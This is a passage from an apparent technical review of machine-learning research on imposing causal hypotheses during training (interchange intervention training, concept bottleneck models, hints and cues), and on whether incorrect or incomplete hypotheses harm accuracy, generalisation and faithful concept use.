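Esponera and Cinà made a similar comparison with a more realistic hypothesis in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*. Their hypothesis was a medical simulator with 13 variables that describe how glucose and insulin move through the body. The simulator's feedback loops did not fit the simple network they wanted to train, so they removed some terms to break the loops, knowing that this made the simulator less accurate about real patients.

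The amended simulator also produced the answers used for training and testing, so the hypothesis was right about the data even though it was wrong about real patients. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of a hypothesis that is wrong about the data. The table shows the average error in predicted blood glucose, in milligrams per decilitre, for 30 simulated patients.

| Time after the meal | Interchange intervention training | Ordinary training |
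|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12.0 | 12.9 |
| 45 minutes | 17.0 | 17.6 |
| 60 minutes | 22.0 | 23.3 |
| 120 minutes | 19.0 | 19.4 |

Interchange intervention training was slightly better every time, but the results of individual runs overlapped, and Esponera and Cinà had too little data for a statistical test. When they repeated the comparison with the original simulator and four network designs, the gains were less consistent. They suggest deliberately adding incorrect knowledge as a future experiment.

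Esponera and Cinà gave the swap loss a weight of 0.75 and the task loss a weight of 0.25, which would make such an experiment a severe test. In the earlier example of an alarm trained on hypothesis 3, these weights would cut the probability of ringing on the input (1, 0, 1) from 57% to 31%, so the alarm would stay silent during the burglary.

Correct hypotheses can also be hard to impose. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, strict training failed on 21 of 30 correct programs. The check after training compared each network only with the program it was supposed to follow, so it cannot show whether strict training caused the failures or whether ordinary training would also have failed on the same tasks with the same networks.

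More evidence comes from neural algorithmic reasoning, where researchers train networks to carry out known algorithms. They usually train the networks on the algorithm's final output and on "hints", which are its intermediate states. For insertion sort, the hints include the list positions the algorithm is currently working on. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) points out that all correct sorting algorithms produce the same final order, but their intermediate steps can be very different. The hints therefore commit the network to one correct method, which may not be the easiest for the network to learn. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes that good hints have to guide the network without adding unnecessary complexity, and that finding them is not trivial.

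*Reasoning Core* (2026) found that including correct steps in training examples can make training less effective. The researchers trained models on parsing and on finding paths through graphs. Some examples contained only the answer, while others also contained every operation of a standard algorithm, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path by repeatedly extending the shortest route found so far. The models trained on answers alone did better on a collection of difficult reasoning problems and at predicting ordinary web text, both when the two groups had the same training budget and when the researchers shortened the steps. The researchers suggest that a model may learn more from seeing how the parts of a problem relate to each other than from copying an algorithm's routine operations. Both tests measured how well the training carried over to other material, so the result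 doesn't show that the steps made the models worse at parsing or finding paths.

Supervising every step can introduce an unintended error. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly to decide whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. Each repetition lets information travel across one more link. The researchers trained one version only on its answer after the last repetition, and another on its answer after every repetition. The second method assumes that the answer is available after the first repetition, which is false for any path longer than one link.

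After a single repetition, the network trained this way was right in roughly 65–70% of cases with 12-link paths. It could not have followed the path by then, so it must have been using some other pattern in the data. The researchers did not set out to test a wrong hypothesis, but this closely resembles assigning a variable to a layer that is too early. Most of the loss in accuracy appeared on paths longer than those in the training data, so the result concerns distribution shift more than ordinary accuracy.

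### Starting points, penalties and hard limits

The same incomplete knowledge can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether training can correct it. Towell and Shavlik showed this in a test that used the promoter rules only as a list of relevant inputs. They built networks whose internal units were linked only to the inputs mentioned in the rules. These networks were less accurate than ordinary networks with links to every input. Restoring a random 5% of the missing links made them more accurate than the ordinary networks. Restoring 15% gave the best results, though even these networks did not match KBANN.

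The list of inputs was equally incomplete in both cases. When it was a hard limit, the network could not use anything the rules left out. With a few extra links, the list still directed the network towards the most useful inputs but no longer excluded all the others. This fits the view that a network needs some access to inputs that an incomplete hypothesis omits, and suggests that a few extra links can be enough.

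The next table sorts the evidence by kind of error and by how the trainer imposes the hypothesis. In the table, "penalty" means an extra loss applied throughout training, such as the swap loss.

| Kind of error | Starting point | Penalty | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing variable or link | Some benefit remains with up to 10% of the rules deleted | Less stable predictions after the removal of one arrow | Large loss: 47.6% of birds identified, against 73.3% with a side channel |
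| Superfluous link | Benefit remains with 50% irrelevant conditions | No visible harm from one extra arrow | No experiment |
| Wrong rule | Worse than no rules once 30% of conditions are reversed | No experiment | No experiment |
| Wrong alignment | No experiment | Lower accuracy with early BERT layers, and a large loss with randomly paired heads | No experiment |

Omissions generally lower accuracy more than unnecessary additions, and false statements lower it more than irrelevant ones. The comparison between columns is less reliable because each method was tested on different tasks and with different amounts of error. Ten per cent of the promoter rules is little more than one rule, whereas the bird networks lacked most of the usual concepts.

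The largest gap in the evidence is how wrong rules affect accuracy under interchange intervention training. KBANN did no worse than an ordinary network until reversed conditions were fairly common in its rules, but it stops enforcing those rules as soon as training begins. The swap loss keeps enforcing the rules during training, so a wrong hypothesis will lower accuracy most when the trainer trusts it enough to give that loss most of the weight.

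## Does better generalisation depend on the hypothesis being right?

On the task with four handwritten digits, interchange intervention training barely changed accuracy on familiar data but raised it from 0% to 94% on pictures with new combinations of digits. The hypothesis was correct, so we can't tell from this result alone whether a wrong one would also have helped. In some other experiments under distribution shift, random information helped at least as much as correct information.

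### Digits in unfamiliar corners

In the four-digit task, the top-left digit is a pointer to the answer. A digit from 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 selects the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 selects the bottom-right. The training pictures never have a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 in the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 in the bottom right. The test uses these missing combinations of digit and position. A person who understood the task would find the test no harder than the training pictures, since every digit appears somewhere in them.

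Geiger and colleagues compared several ways of training the same image network. The last column shows interchange intervention accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, new combinations | Swaps matched, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Auxiliary classifiers | 99.6% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 99.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.6% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
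| Interchange intervention training and auxiliary classifiers | 99.6% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange intervention training without typing | 99.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Guessing at random would give about 10%, so ordinary training did worse than chance. The network had probably learned which digits never appear in which corner, so it ruled out the answers the test required. Auxiliary classifiers didn't help, even though their labels for the four digits were correct. Like the network, the classifier for the top-right corner never saw a 1 there during training.

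The last row differs from the other swap-trained rows only in whether typing was used. Typing allows the swaps between corners described earlier, such as copying the activations for a 1 in the bottom left into the neurons for the top right. If the pointer selects the top right, the hypothesis gives the label 1. The network is therefore trained on cases with a 1 in the top right, although no training picture has one there. Without typing, the top-right neurons receive activations only from the top-right corners of other training pictures, none of which contains a 1.

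The untyped network matched the hypothesis on 99.5% of swaps in the training data, slightly more than the typed network's 99.0%, but it failed almost completely on the new combinations. The untyped hypothesis contained nothing false, but it left out the fact that a digit means the same thing in every corner, which the test depended on.

Data augmentation can supply the same fact without changing any activations. Geiger and colleagues copied a corner of one picture into a random corner of another and used the hypothesis to label the result. This gave 90.9%, so most of the benefit doesn't require swaps inside the network. On their task about the logical relation between two sentences, augmentation gave perfect accuracy but very low interchange intervention accuracy. A network can therefore generalise well even if the hypothesis used to label its training data doesn't describe its internal steps,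 as long as the labels are right.

### New commands on a grid

A correct hypothesis helped less consistently on ReaSCAN, a navigation task. The network receives a map of a grid and a command to go to an object, such as a small red square, and must produce a sequence of moves. The hypothesis has four steps: reading the object's size, colour and shape from the command, finding the object on the map, calculating its horizontal and vertical distance, and turning those distances into moves.

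Geiger and colleagues held out four kinds of example from training:

- **New colour:** commands that mention a yellow square. The network had seen yellow circles and red squares.
- **New size:** commands that mention a small cylinder.
- **New direction:** objects to the south-west of the starting point, which require three left turns.
- **New length:** routes of 11 to 13 moves, when no training route had more than 10.

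The table shows the percentage of move sequences that were exactly right, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Auxiliary classifiers | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Interchange intervention training | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

The hypothesis gives the right answer in all four tests, but it helped much more with new combinations of words than with new kinds of route. This may be partly because it treats the whole sequence of moves as a single output. It specifies how far away the object is, but has no intermediate steps for building an unfamiliar route.

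None of these experiments used a deliberately wrong hypothesis. They compared a correct hypothesis with no hypothesis, and a more detailed one with a less detailed one. The hypothesis's content matters in the second comparison, since the setups that produced 0.1% and 93.9% differed only in typing.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Koh and colleagues found that concept bottlenecks also help under distribution shift. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, one type for each species. In training, for example, all robins might appear against the sky. They then reassigned the backgrounds for the test, so that robins might appear on grass. An ordinary network misidentified about 63% of the birds, while the concept bottlenecks misidentified 48% to 50%, depending on how they were trained.

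Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, and each appears against a different background, so no single background predicts black wings. An ordinary network learns to identify the species directly, and can use the background to do so. The bottlenecks still got about half the birds wrong, so they still depended partly on the background.

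Networks that let extra information bypass the concepts may lose some of this protection. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that correcting the concepts by hand improved such networks' answers less than it should have when inputs were unlike the training data. The extra information was no longer reliable, and correcting a concept did not remove it.

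These studies did not test a bottleneck with meaningless concepts, so the improvement could come from having to predict many shared labels, whatever the labels mean.

### Random cues that worked as well as human ones

In their study of questions about pictures, Shrestha and colleagues included a control in which the cues about where to look were deliberately wrong. Such cues are only an analogue of a causal hypothesis.

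The most common answers in the VQA-CPv2 dataset differ between the training and test sets. For yes-or-no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in the test.

One of the methods Shrestha and colleagues examined, HINT, measures how much a small change in each image region would change the network's confidence in the right answer. It ranks the regions by this measure and penalises the network when the ranking differs from a human ranking. They repeated the training with the human importance scores reversed, so that the regions people had ignored counted as the most important. They also tried random importance scores, and in one version they drew new ones on every pass through the data. Finally, they dropped the importance scores and added a penalty that pushed the network's score for every answer, right or wrong, towards zero.

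| Training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQA-CPv2, training data | Data without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| Human cues | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| Reversed cues | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| Random cues, fixed | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| Random cues, changing | 48.1% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| Penalty on every answer, for 1% of examples | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

The differences between human, reversed and random cues were not statistically significant. A second cue method, SCR, also scored about the same with every kind of cue, between 49.1% and 49.2%. With HINT, the networks trained with human cues and those trained with random cues were both right or both wrong on at least 90% of the test questions.

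This fits their view that the extra training made the networks forget which answers were common. Suppose 70% of the answers are "no" in training and 30% in the test. A network that always answers "no" scores 30% on the test, but one that has forgotten which answer was common and answers at random scores 50%, without using the picture any better. The same forgetting lowers accuracy when the common answers are the same in training and test, as the last column of the table shows.

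The breakdown by question type supports this account. Human cues raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and fixed random cues raised it to 66.9%. On questions with numerical answers, both kinds of cue raised accuracy from 12.0% to 13.8%. On all other questions, accuracy stayed close to its original 47.2%, at 47.5% with human cues and 46.9% with random ones.

However, the network had not followed the human cues closely. After training with HINT, the region that most affected its answer was one of the three most relevant for only 30% of the questions it answered correctly. The experiment therefore compares correct and incorrect cues that the network mostly ignored. It shows that these training methods don't need correct cues, but not that a network would do equally well if it actually used the wrong parts of a picture.

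### A stricter loss and better cues

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, repeated the random-cue control with losses that are harder to satisfy without using the right regions. They trained a network to do four things:

- answer correctly when it receives only the important regions
- become unsure when it receives only the unimportant ones
- give unimportant regions no weight
- rank the regions by importance as the cues do

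The first two losses measure how removing parts of the picture affects the answer, which makes them closer to interchange intervention training. The table shows accuracy on three sets of questions whose common answers differed between training and testing.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes) | GQA (photographs) | VQA-HAT (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
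| Correct cues | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| Random cues | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

With these losses, correct cues helped and random cues did harm. The same was true without a shift. On the computer-generated scenes, correct cues raised accuracy from 71.4% to 72.8%, and random cues lowered it to 69.7%. One would expect this pattern if the network were using the cues and not just forgetting common answers.

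Even so, part of the gain did not depend on the content of the hypothesis. Training the network to answer with randomly chosen regions removed raised accuracy on the computer-generated scenes from 36.8% to 39.1%. Using the correct cues to choose the regions raised it to 40.9%. More than half the benefit of this loss therefore came from practice with incomplete pictures.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether reliance on the right regions predicts accuracy under distribution shift. Across many networks, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding three measures of reliance on the right regions did not improve the prediction (correlation 0.85). So although correct cues improved generalisation, measuring how well a network followed them did not help predict which networks would generalise best.

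The "correct" cues in this research also contained many errors. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), the networks received lists of objects from a separate detection program rather than whole pictures, and that program often missed or misidentified objects. Only 30% of the training questions in the GQA experiments included all the visual information needed to answer them. Researchers had also matched cues to objects by location alone, which marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant. When Reich and Schultz checked what the objects were, the average fell to 2.6.

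They corrected both problems by adding the missing information to the training data and matching cues to objects by content as well as location. They then tested the networks on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. Under distribution shift, the full set of VisFIS losses raised accuracy on these questions by 1.7 percentage points with the original training data (from 55.9% to 57.6%) and by 6.3 points with the corrected data (from 62.5% to 68.8%). HINT lowered accuracy by 1.1 points with the original data but raised it by 1.6 with the corrected data. On VQA-HAT, where the annotations were less suitable, the corrections did not consistently help.

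This reply weakens the conclusion that content doesn't matter, because the earlier comparison was between random cues and cues that were already partly wrong. But it doesn't overturn the result for HINT on VQA-CPv2, because Reich and Schultz compared more accurate cues with less accurate ones and did not repeat the comparison with random cues.

High accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 test is also weak evidence that a network uses the picture. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that a standard network gave about 72% of its correct answers on this test without relying on the relevant objects.

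They therefore built a test that is difficult to pass without looking at the input. They kept each question but changed the relevant object in the input, for example from a cat to a dog, which changed the right answer. On the original inputs, the standard network scored 40.1% and a system with hand-written rules for finding the relevant object scored 39.1%. On the altered inputs, the standard network scored 16.3% and the system with hand-written rules scored 81.2%. Training on the corrected data raised the standard network's score on the altered inputs to 64.4%, while the common answers in training stayed the same.

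### Search steps from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues tested incorrect intermediate steps more directly. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, the steps of a search, and a correct path. The steps came from A*, an algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. They included each cell the search added to its list or finished exploring, along with both distances.

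For the swapped version, the researchers kept every maze with its correct path but replaced its search steps with those from another maze. These steps had the right format but the wrong start, goal and walls. The researchers trained one pair of networks on 500,000 mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. They trained a second pair on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops and open spaces. The table shows the percentage of valid paths on 1,000 test mazes of each type.

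| Training mazes and steps | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no steps | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct steps | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped steps | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct steps | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped steps | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

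Kruskal and depth-first mazes, like Wilson mazes, have no loops, while a drunkard's walk carves out open, cave-like spaces. Training on Wilson mazes gave similar results with swapped and correct steps on all the mazes without loops. When the training mazes had random walls, swapped steps gave better results on every type, by up to 33 percentage points. This advantage persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different starting weights and a different shuffle of the steps.

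The networks trained on correct steps did not reliably run the algorithm. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program to check every step against the rules of A*. When the network trained on random walls found a valid path through a new maze of the same type, its steps were valid only 81% of the time. In a separate experiment with Wilson mazes, they tested searches longer than any in training. The share of valid paths fell from 68% at familiar lengths to 16% at the longest, and only 52% of those valid paths came with valid steps. A* works for searches of any length, so a network that had learned it should not have failed like this.

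Further training had a similar result. When the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths, the network trained on random-wall mazes with correct steps improved from 56% to 89% on random-wall mazes. But the share of its valid paths that came with valid steps fell from 81% to 43%.

Correct steps may even do harm on unfamiliar mazes if the network relies on them, because an early mistake in the steps it writes can lead to a wrong path. Relying on swapped steps would not have helped a network during training, because they never matched the maze. The errors partly fit this explanation. After Wilson training, 36% of the correct-step network's search records were malformed, compared with 10% of the swapped-step network's.

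Valmeekam and colleagues got a different result when they trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. This language model has 8 billion parameters and had already been trained on a large amount of text. It did better with correct steps than with swapped steps on all five types of maze. On depth-first mazes, it found valid paths 99.3% of the time with correct steps, 76.6% with swapped steps and 78.2% with no steps. Swapped steps were slightly worse than no steps on most types, and much worse on the drunkard's walk, where accuracy was 38.1% with swapped steps and 61.5% with none. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their earlier ones, since the model did much better after training on swapped steps than before any maze training. But the comparison with no steps suggests that the model improved because of the mazes and paths, and that the swapped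 steps added nothing.

### What separates the cases

The next table lists the experiments that compare a correct hypothesis, or correct cues or steps, with none. Each number is the change in accuracy under distribution shift, in percentage points. The maze results are for depth-first mazes.

| Experiment | Correct content | Random or swapped content |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits, typed swaps | +93.9 | not tested |
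| Birds on new backgrounds, concept bottleneck | about +14 | not tested |
| Questions about pictures, ranking of regions (HINT) | +8.1 | +8.0 |
| Questions about pictures, removal of regions (VisFIS) | +7.0 | −3.5 |
| Mazes, training from scratch | +54.0 | +52.6 |
| Mazes, pretrained language model | +21.1 | −1.6 |

One difference is whether the training loss depends on how the network uses the intermediate information. VisFIS removes regions of the picture and checks the answer, so a network trained on random cues has to learn to answer from the wrong regions. The loss on written search steps only trains the network to write the steps, so the network can still work out the path from the maze itself.

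This doesn't explain everything, because the pretrained model had the same kind of loss on its written steps as the smaller networks, yet only correct steps helped it. It could already solve most depth-first mazes after training on paths alone, whereas the small Wilson-trained network solved none. Perhaps any consistent intermediate text helps a network that can't otherwise learn the task, and the content matters more for a network that can. The two experiments also differed in model size, amount of data and training method, so this is only a guess.

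The other difference is how much a network can gain on the test by forgetting a bias. Random guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions, so a network can gain a lot by forgetting which answer was common. Guessing gets only 10% on the four-digit task, so a penalty that just made the network forget which digits belonged in which corners could raise its accuracy from 0% to about 10%. To reach 94%, the network also has to identify the digit that the pointer selects.

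The HINT results therefore don't transfer directly to interchange intervention training. The digit results also don't prove that only a correct hypothesis would have worked, because nobody tried an incorrect one.

### A wrong hypothesis of equal size

Comparing training on a correct hypothesis with training on no hypothesis doesn't isolate the effect of correctness. The swap loss also gives the network extra training examples, puts it into internal states that no ordinary input produces, and makes the training data harder to fit, and any of these could improve generalisation. A better control is a wrong hypothesis with the same number of variables and links, the same alignment, the same number of swaps and the same weight on the swap loss. About the same share of swaps should also change the answer. Any remaining difference in test accuracy should then come from the content of the hypotheses.

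Random labels for an intermediate step are not enough to test whether the hypothesis has to be right, because the network can only memorise or ignore labels that follow no rule. It can learn a consistent false rule and apply it to new data, which makes such a rule a more realistic model of human error. The reversed cues in the study by Shrestha and colleagues were consistently wrong, but HINT did not make the network follow even the correct cues closely.

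A researcher could replace the 112 real attributes of each bird species with made-up ones. Many species, seen against different backgrounds, would still share each attribute, so the explanation from Koh and colleagues predicts some protection against new backgrounds. But made-up attributes don't correspond to anything visible on the bird, so the network would have to recognise the species before it could predict them, and the background would be an easy way to do that.

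A control for the digits could use a hypothesis that never gives a wrong answer. It could record the bottom-left digit plus 1 and the bottom-right digit plus 2, wrapping from 9 to 0, and subtract the extra amount if the pointer selects that corner. This hypothesis has the same variables and links as the original and gives the same answer for every picture, including the test pictures. The two would differ only on the typed swaps. Copying a 4 from the bottom left into the top right would carry over the recorded value 5, so the label would be 5 instead of 4.

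In the early layer that Geiger and colleagues used for their swaps, a 4 should produce nearly the same activations in every corner, so the network would receive conflicting labels for nearly identical internal states. Accuracy on the new combinations should fall well below 94% if the content of the hypothesis matters. If it stayed near 94%, the benefit would have to come from the swapping itself.

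## Does the network compute what it was trained to show?

Koh and colleagues called their networks bottlenecks because the answer depends on the input only through the concept scores. The concepts themselves may not determine the answer, though, because a score can carry information that its name doesn't describe. Anyone who interprets such a score by its name gets a wrong account of how the network reached its answer, even when the answer and all the concept labels are right. Researchers have tested for this extra information using lists of concepts that were deliberately incomplete, irrelevant or random.

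### Concepts that should have been useless

Margeloiu and colleagues trained networks to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from each of the ten concepts separately. For comparison, they gave a predictor the true value of the same concept. The table shows the typical error in the grade. The middle column is an average over the ten concepts.

| Source of the concepts | One concept | All ten concepts |
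|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |

When the true concept values were used, going from one concept to ten cut the error by about three-quarters. With joint training, the same increase made little difference, so a single score, nominally for something like bone spurs, must already have carried most of the network's information about the grade. Independent training gave about the same error as using the true value of a single concept, as one would expect if nothing leaked.

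They also measured how much each concept contributed to each of the bird networks' answers. If a network used its concepts as intended, these contributions should match those in a predictor that received the true concepts. The match was moderate after sequential training (an R² of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match) and weak after joint training (0.24).

Another test highlighted the pixels that most affected each concept score. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg, even after independent training. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that the highlighting methods may not suit these networks. But the result would make sense if the networks recognised the species first, because all birds of a species had the same concept labels.

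Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts whose labels contained no information. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor to recognise those two digits, so the correct label for both concepts was "absent" in every picture. They then kept this predictor unchanged and trained a second network to tell from its two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The true concept labels would have given 50% accuracy, but the scores gave 69%.

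This was possible because the scores varied slightly from picture to picture. The score for "is a 4" correlated with the main direction in which the pictures differed (−0.72), and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The concept scores correctly indicated that a picture was neither a 4 nor a 5, but this was not why the network answered "odd".

In a similar experiment by Lockhart and colleagues, unrounded scores gave 67% accuracy and rounded scores gave 50%. They also averaged many rounded predictions, each made with a different random set of neurons switched off. Accuracy on the digits stayed at 50%, but on an artificial task where uncertainty about a concept was a real clue to the answer, it rose from 52% to 95%. Averaging can therefore preserve a network's uncertainty about a concept while removing at least some of the leakage.

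Mahinpei and colleagues then tested random concepts. They drew random boundaries through the space of possible pictures and defined each concept as being on one side of a boundary. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | True yes-or-no values | Scores from the concept predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
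| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network using a hundred meaningless concepts reached 92% accuracy, compared with 99% for a network that used the pixels directly. A researcher who saw only the 92% might have concluded that the concepts were well chosen.

Another of their tests used an incomplete list of concepts. The answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the network had concepts for only two of them. Knowing only the signs of those two gives 75% accuracy, because the answer is certain when the signs match and a guess when they differ. The jointly trained network exceeded 90%.

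Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Even when the list was complete, the scores weakly predicted each other's concepts, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that the learned answer predictor overstated the importance of one concept, so its weights were not a reliable guide to the real rule.

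### How much leaks, and when

Parisini and colleagues wanted a measure of leakage that would allow comparisons between networks. For leakage about the answer, they compare the information in a concept's score with the information in the true concept:

task leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

Here Ĉᵢ is the score, Cᵢ is the true concept, Y is the answer, and H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the earlier alarm example, the score for V contained all 0.95 bits of information about the answer, while the true V contained only 0.47, so the leakage is 0.51. A negative difference counts as zero because it means the network learned the concept badly.

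Their measure of leakage between concepts i and j has the same form:

max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

They average each measure over all concepts. They conclude that one network leaks more than another only if one measure is clearly higher and the other is not clearly lower.

Ordinary accuracy is not enough to tell whether a network computes what it was trained to show. Two networks had to choose among 12 answers about simple three-dimensional scenes, using six concepts. They differed only in λ, the weight on the concept labels, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. Both got essentially every concept and answer right. Parisini and colleagues then replaced the concept scores with the true values, which should have changed nothing. The network with the larger λ stayed at 100% accuracy, but the other fell to about 33%. Its scores had all been on the correct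 side of the line between "present" and "absent", but its answers depended on their exact values.

To test incomplete hypotheses, they removed concepts from five datasets. The last column of the table shows how accurately a separate predictor could answer from the true values of the remaining concepts. With no concepts removed, the predictor was right essentially every time.

| Data | Concepts removed | Accuracy from the remaining true concepts |
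|---|---|---|
| Three positive or negative quantities | 1 of 3 | 79% |
| Flat shapes | 2 of 5 | 75% |
| Three-dimensional scenes | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| Birds | 90 of 112 | 84% |
| Skin lesions | 8 of 18 | 84% |

They trained networks on each dataset with a low, medium and high λ, which gave 15 comparisons between a complete and an incomplete list. In 14 of them, the networks with the incomplete list leaked more. These networks leaked enough at a low λ to answer about as accurately as those with complete lists, but became less accurate at a high λ.

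A second experiment tested hypotheses whose rule was too simple. The answer predictor could only add up weighted concepts, but the researchers changed three tasks so that the answer also depended on combinations of concepts. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, which fits their explanation that the concept scores then encode information about the combinations.

The evidence from one of these three tasks is hard to interpret. Its new rule, as stated, works out to c₃ AND (c₁ OR c₂), which is the alarm rule with different letters. A weighted sum with a threshold can compute this rule exactly, as 2a + b + c > 2.5 does for the alarm. Yet a predictor of this kind, trained on the true concepts, reportedly reached only 69%. The other two tasks have more complicated rules and don't raise this problem.

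### Why stronger supervision does not remove it

Increasing λ reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero. Extra information in a score adds very little to the concept loss, so in the alarm example λ had to exceed about 88 before leakage stopped lowering the total loss.

Training tended to fail before λ reached such values. On the data with three quantities, only three of five networks passed 90% accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On the three-dimensional scenes, very large values made leakage rise again. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, however large λ was. When the answer predictor was too simple, even a high λ generally left some of the extra leakage.

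The concept loss also doesn't penalise a score for carrying information beyond the concept. It only checks that the concept can be predicted from the score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a predictor that works in reverse, guessing each unit's value from the true concept. If a unit also signalled an open window, its value would be harder to guess.

### Labels from foundation models

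Human concept labels are expensive, so some researchers get them from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared these labels with human ones. They used the same list of concepts for both, so any difference came from the labels and the training method. Many of the foundation models' labels were wrong, though nobody had made them wrong on purpose.

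The tasks were to spot a red pill-shaped object in a computer-generated scene, predict the recorded gender of a celebrity from 39 other attributes, and identify birds. The foundation models were CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a description, and Grounding DINO, which looks for described objects. The table gives F1 scores for answers and AUC scores for concepts. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

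| Task | Source of labels | Answers (F1) | Concepts (AUC) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red pill | People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Red pill | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Red pill | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Celebrities | People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Celebrities | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Celebrities | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | People | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
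| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

With CLIP's labels, the networks answered about as well as those trained on human labels, but their concepts were far worse. AUCs below 0.5 would normally mean that the scores were reversed, so the exact values are hard to interpret, but the gap is large on all three tasks. Grounding DINO's labels agreed closely with the human ones for birds, but no foundation model labelled the computer-generated scenes well.

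To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues ranked concepts by how strongly their true values correlated with the answer. They started with the least correlated concepts, which should have been the least useful, and trained one classifier on the true values and another on the corresponding scores. They then repeated this with more and more concepts. Leakage is the average amount by which the classifier trained on scores did better, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

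The bird results show a limit of all these measures. With CLIP's labels, the concepts were poor and the answers fairly good, yet leakage was almost zero. Leakage measures how much information a score contains, but not whether that information is about the concept the score is named after. Suppose an installer swapped the labels of the alarm's door sensor b and window sensor c. Each score would still contain exactly as much information about the answer as the concept it was named after does, because b and c play the same role in a AND (b OR c). Both of Parisini and colleagues' measures would be zero and the alarm would always be right, but it would report a break-in through the door whenever a burglar came through the window.

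The networks probably answered well on birds largely because of earlier training. All but one of the methods for birds started with an image network already trained on the bird photographs. The exception scored 0.27 on the answers, which Debole and colleagues attribute to its lack of such training.

### Parts of the network outside the hypothesis

Interchange intervention training prevents some of these problems because it tests how changing the aligned parts affects the answer. But the unaligned parts can still affect the answer, even when the hypothesis is correct. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a network that computes 3x + 2 has two spare nodes, one that adds x and one that subtracts it, so they normally cancel out. With x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source, swapping only the spare node that adds x gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although the hypothesis predicts 5.

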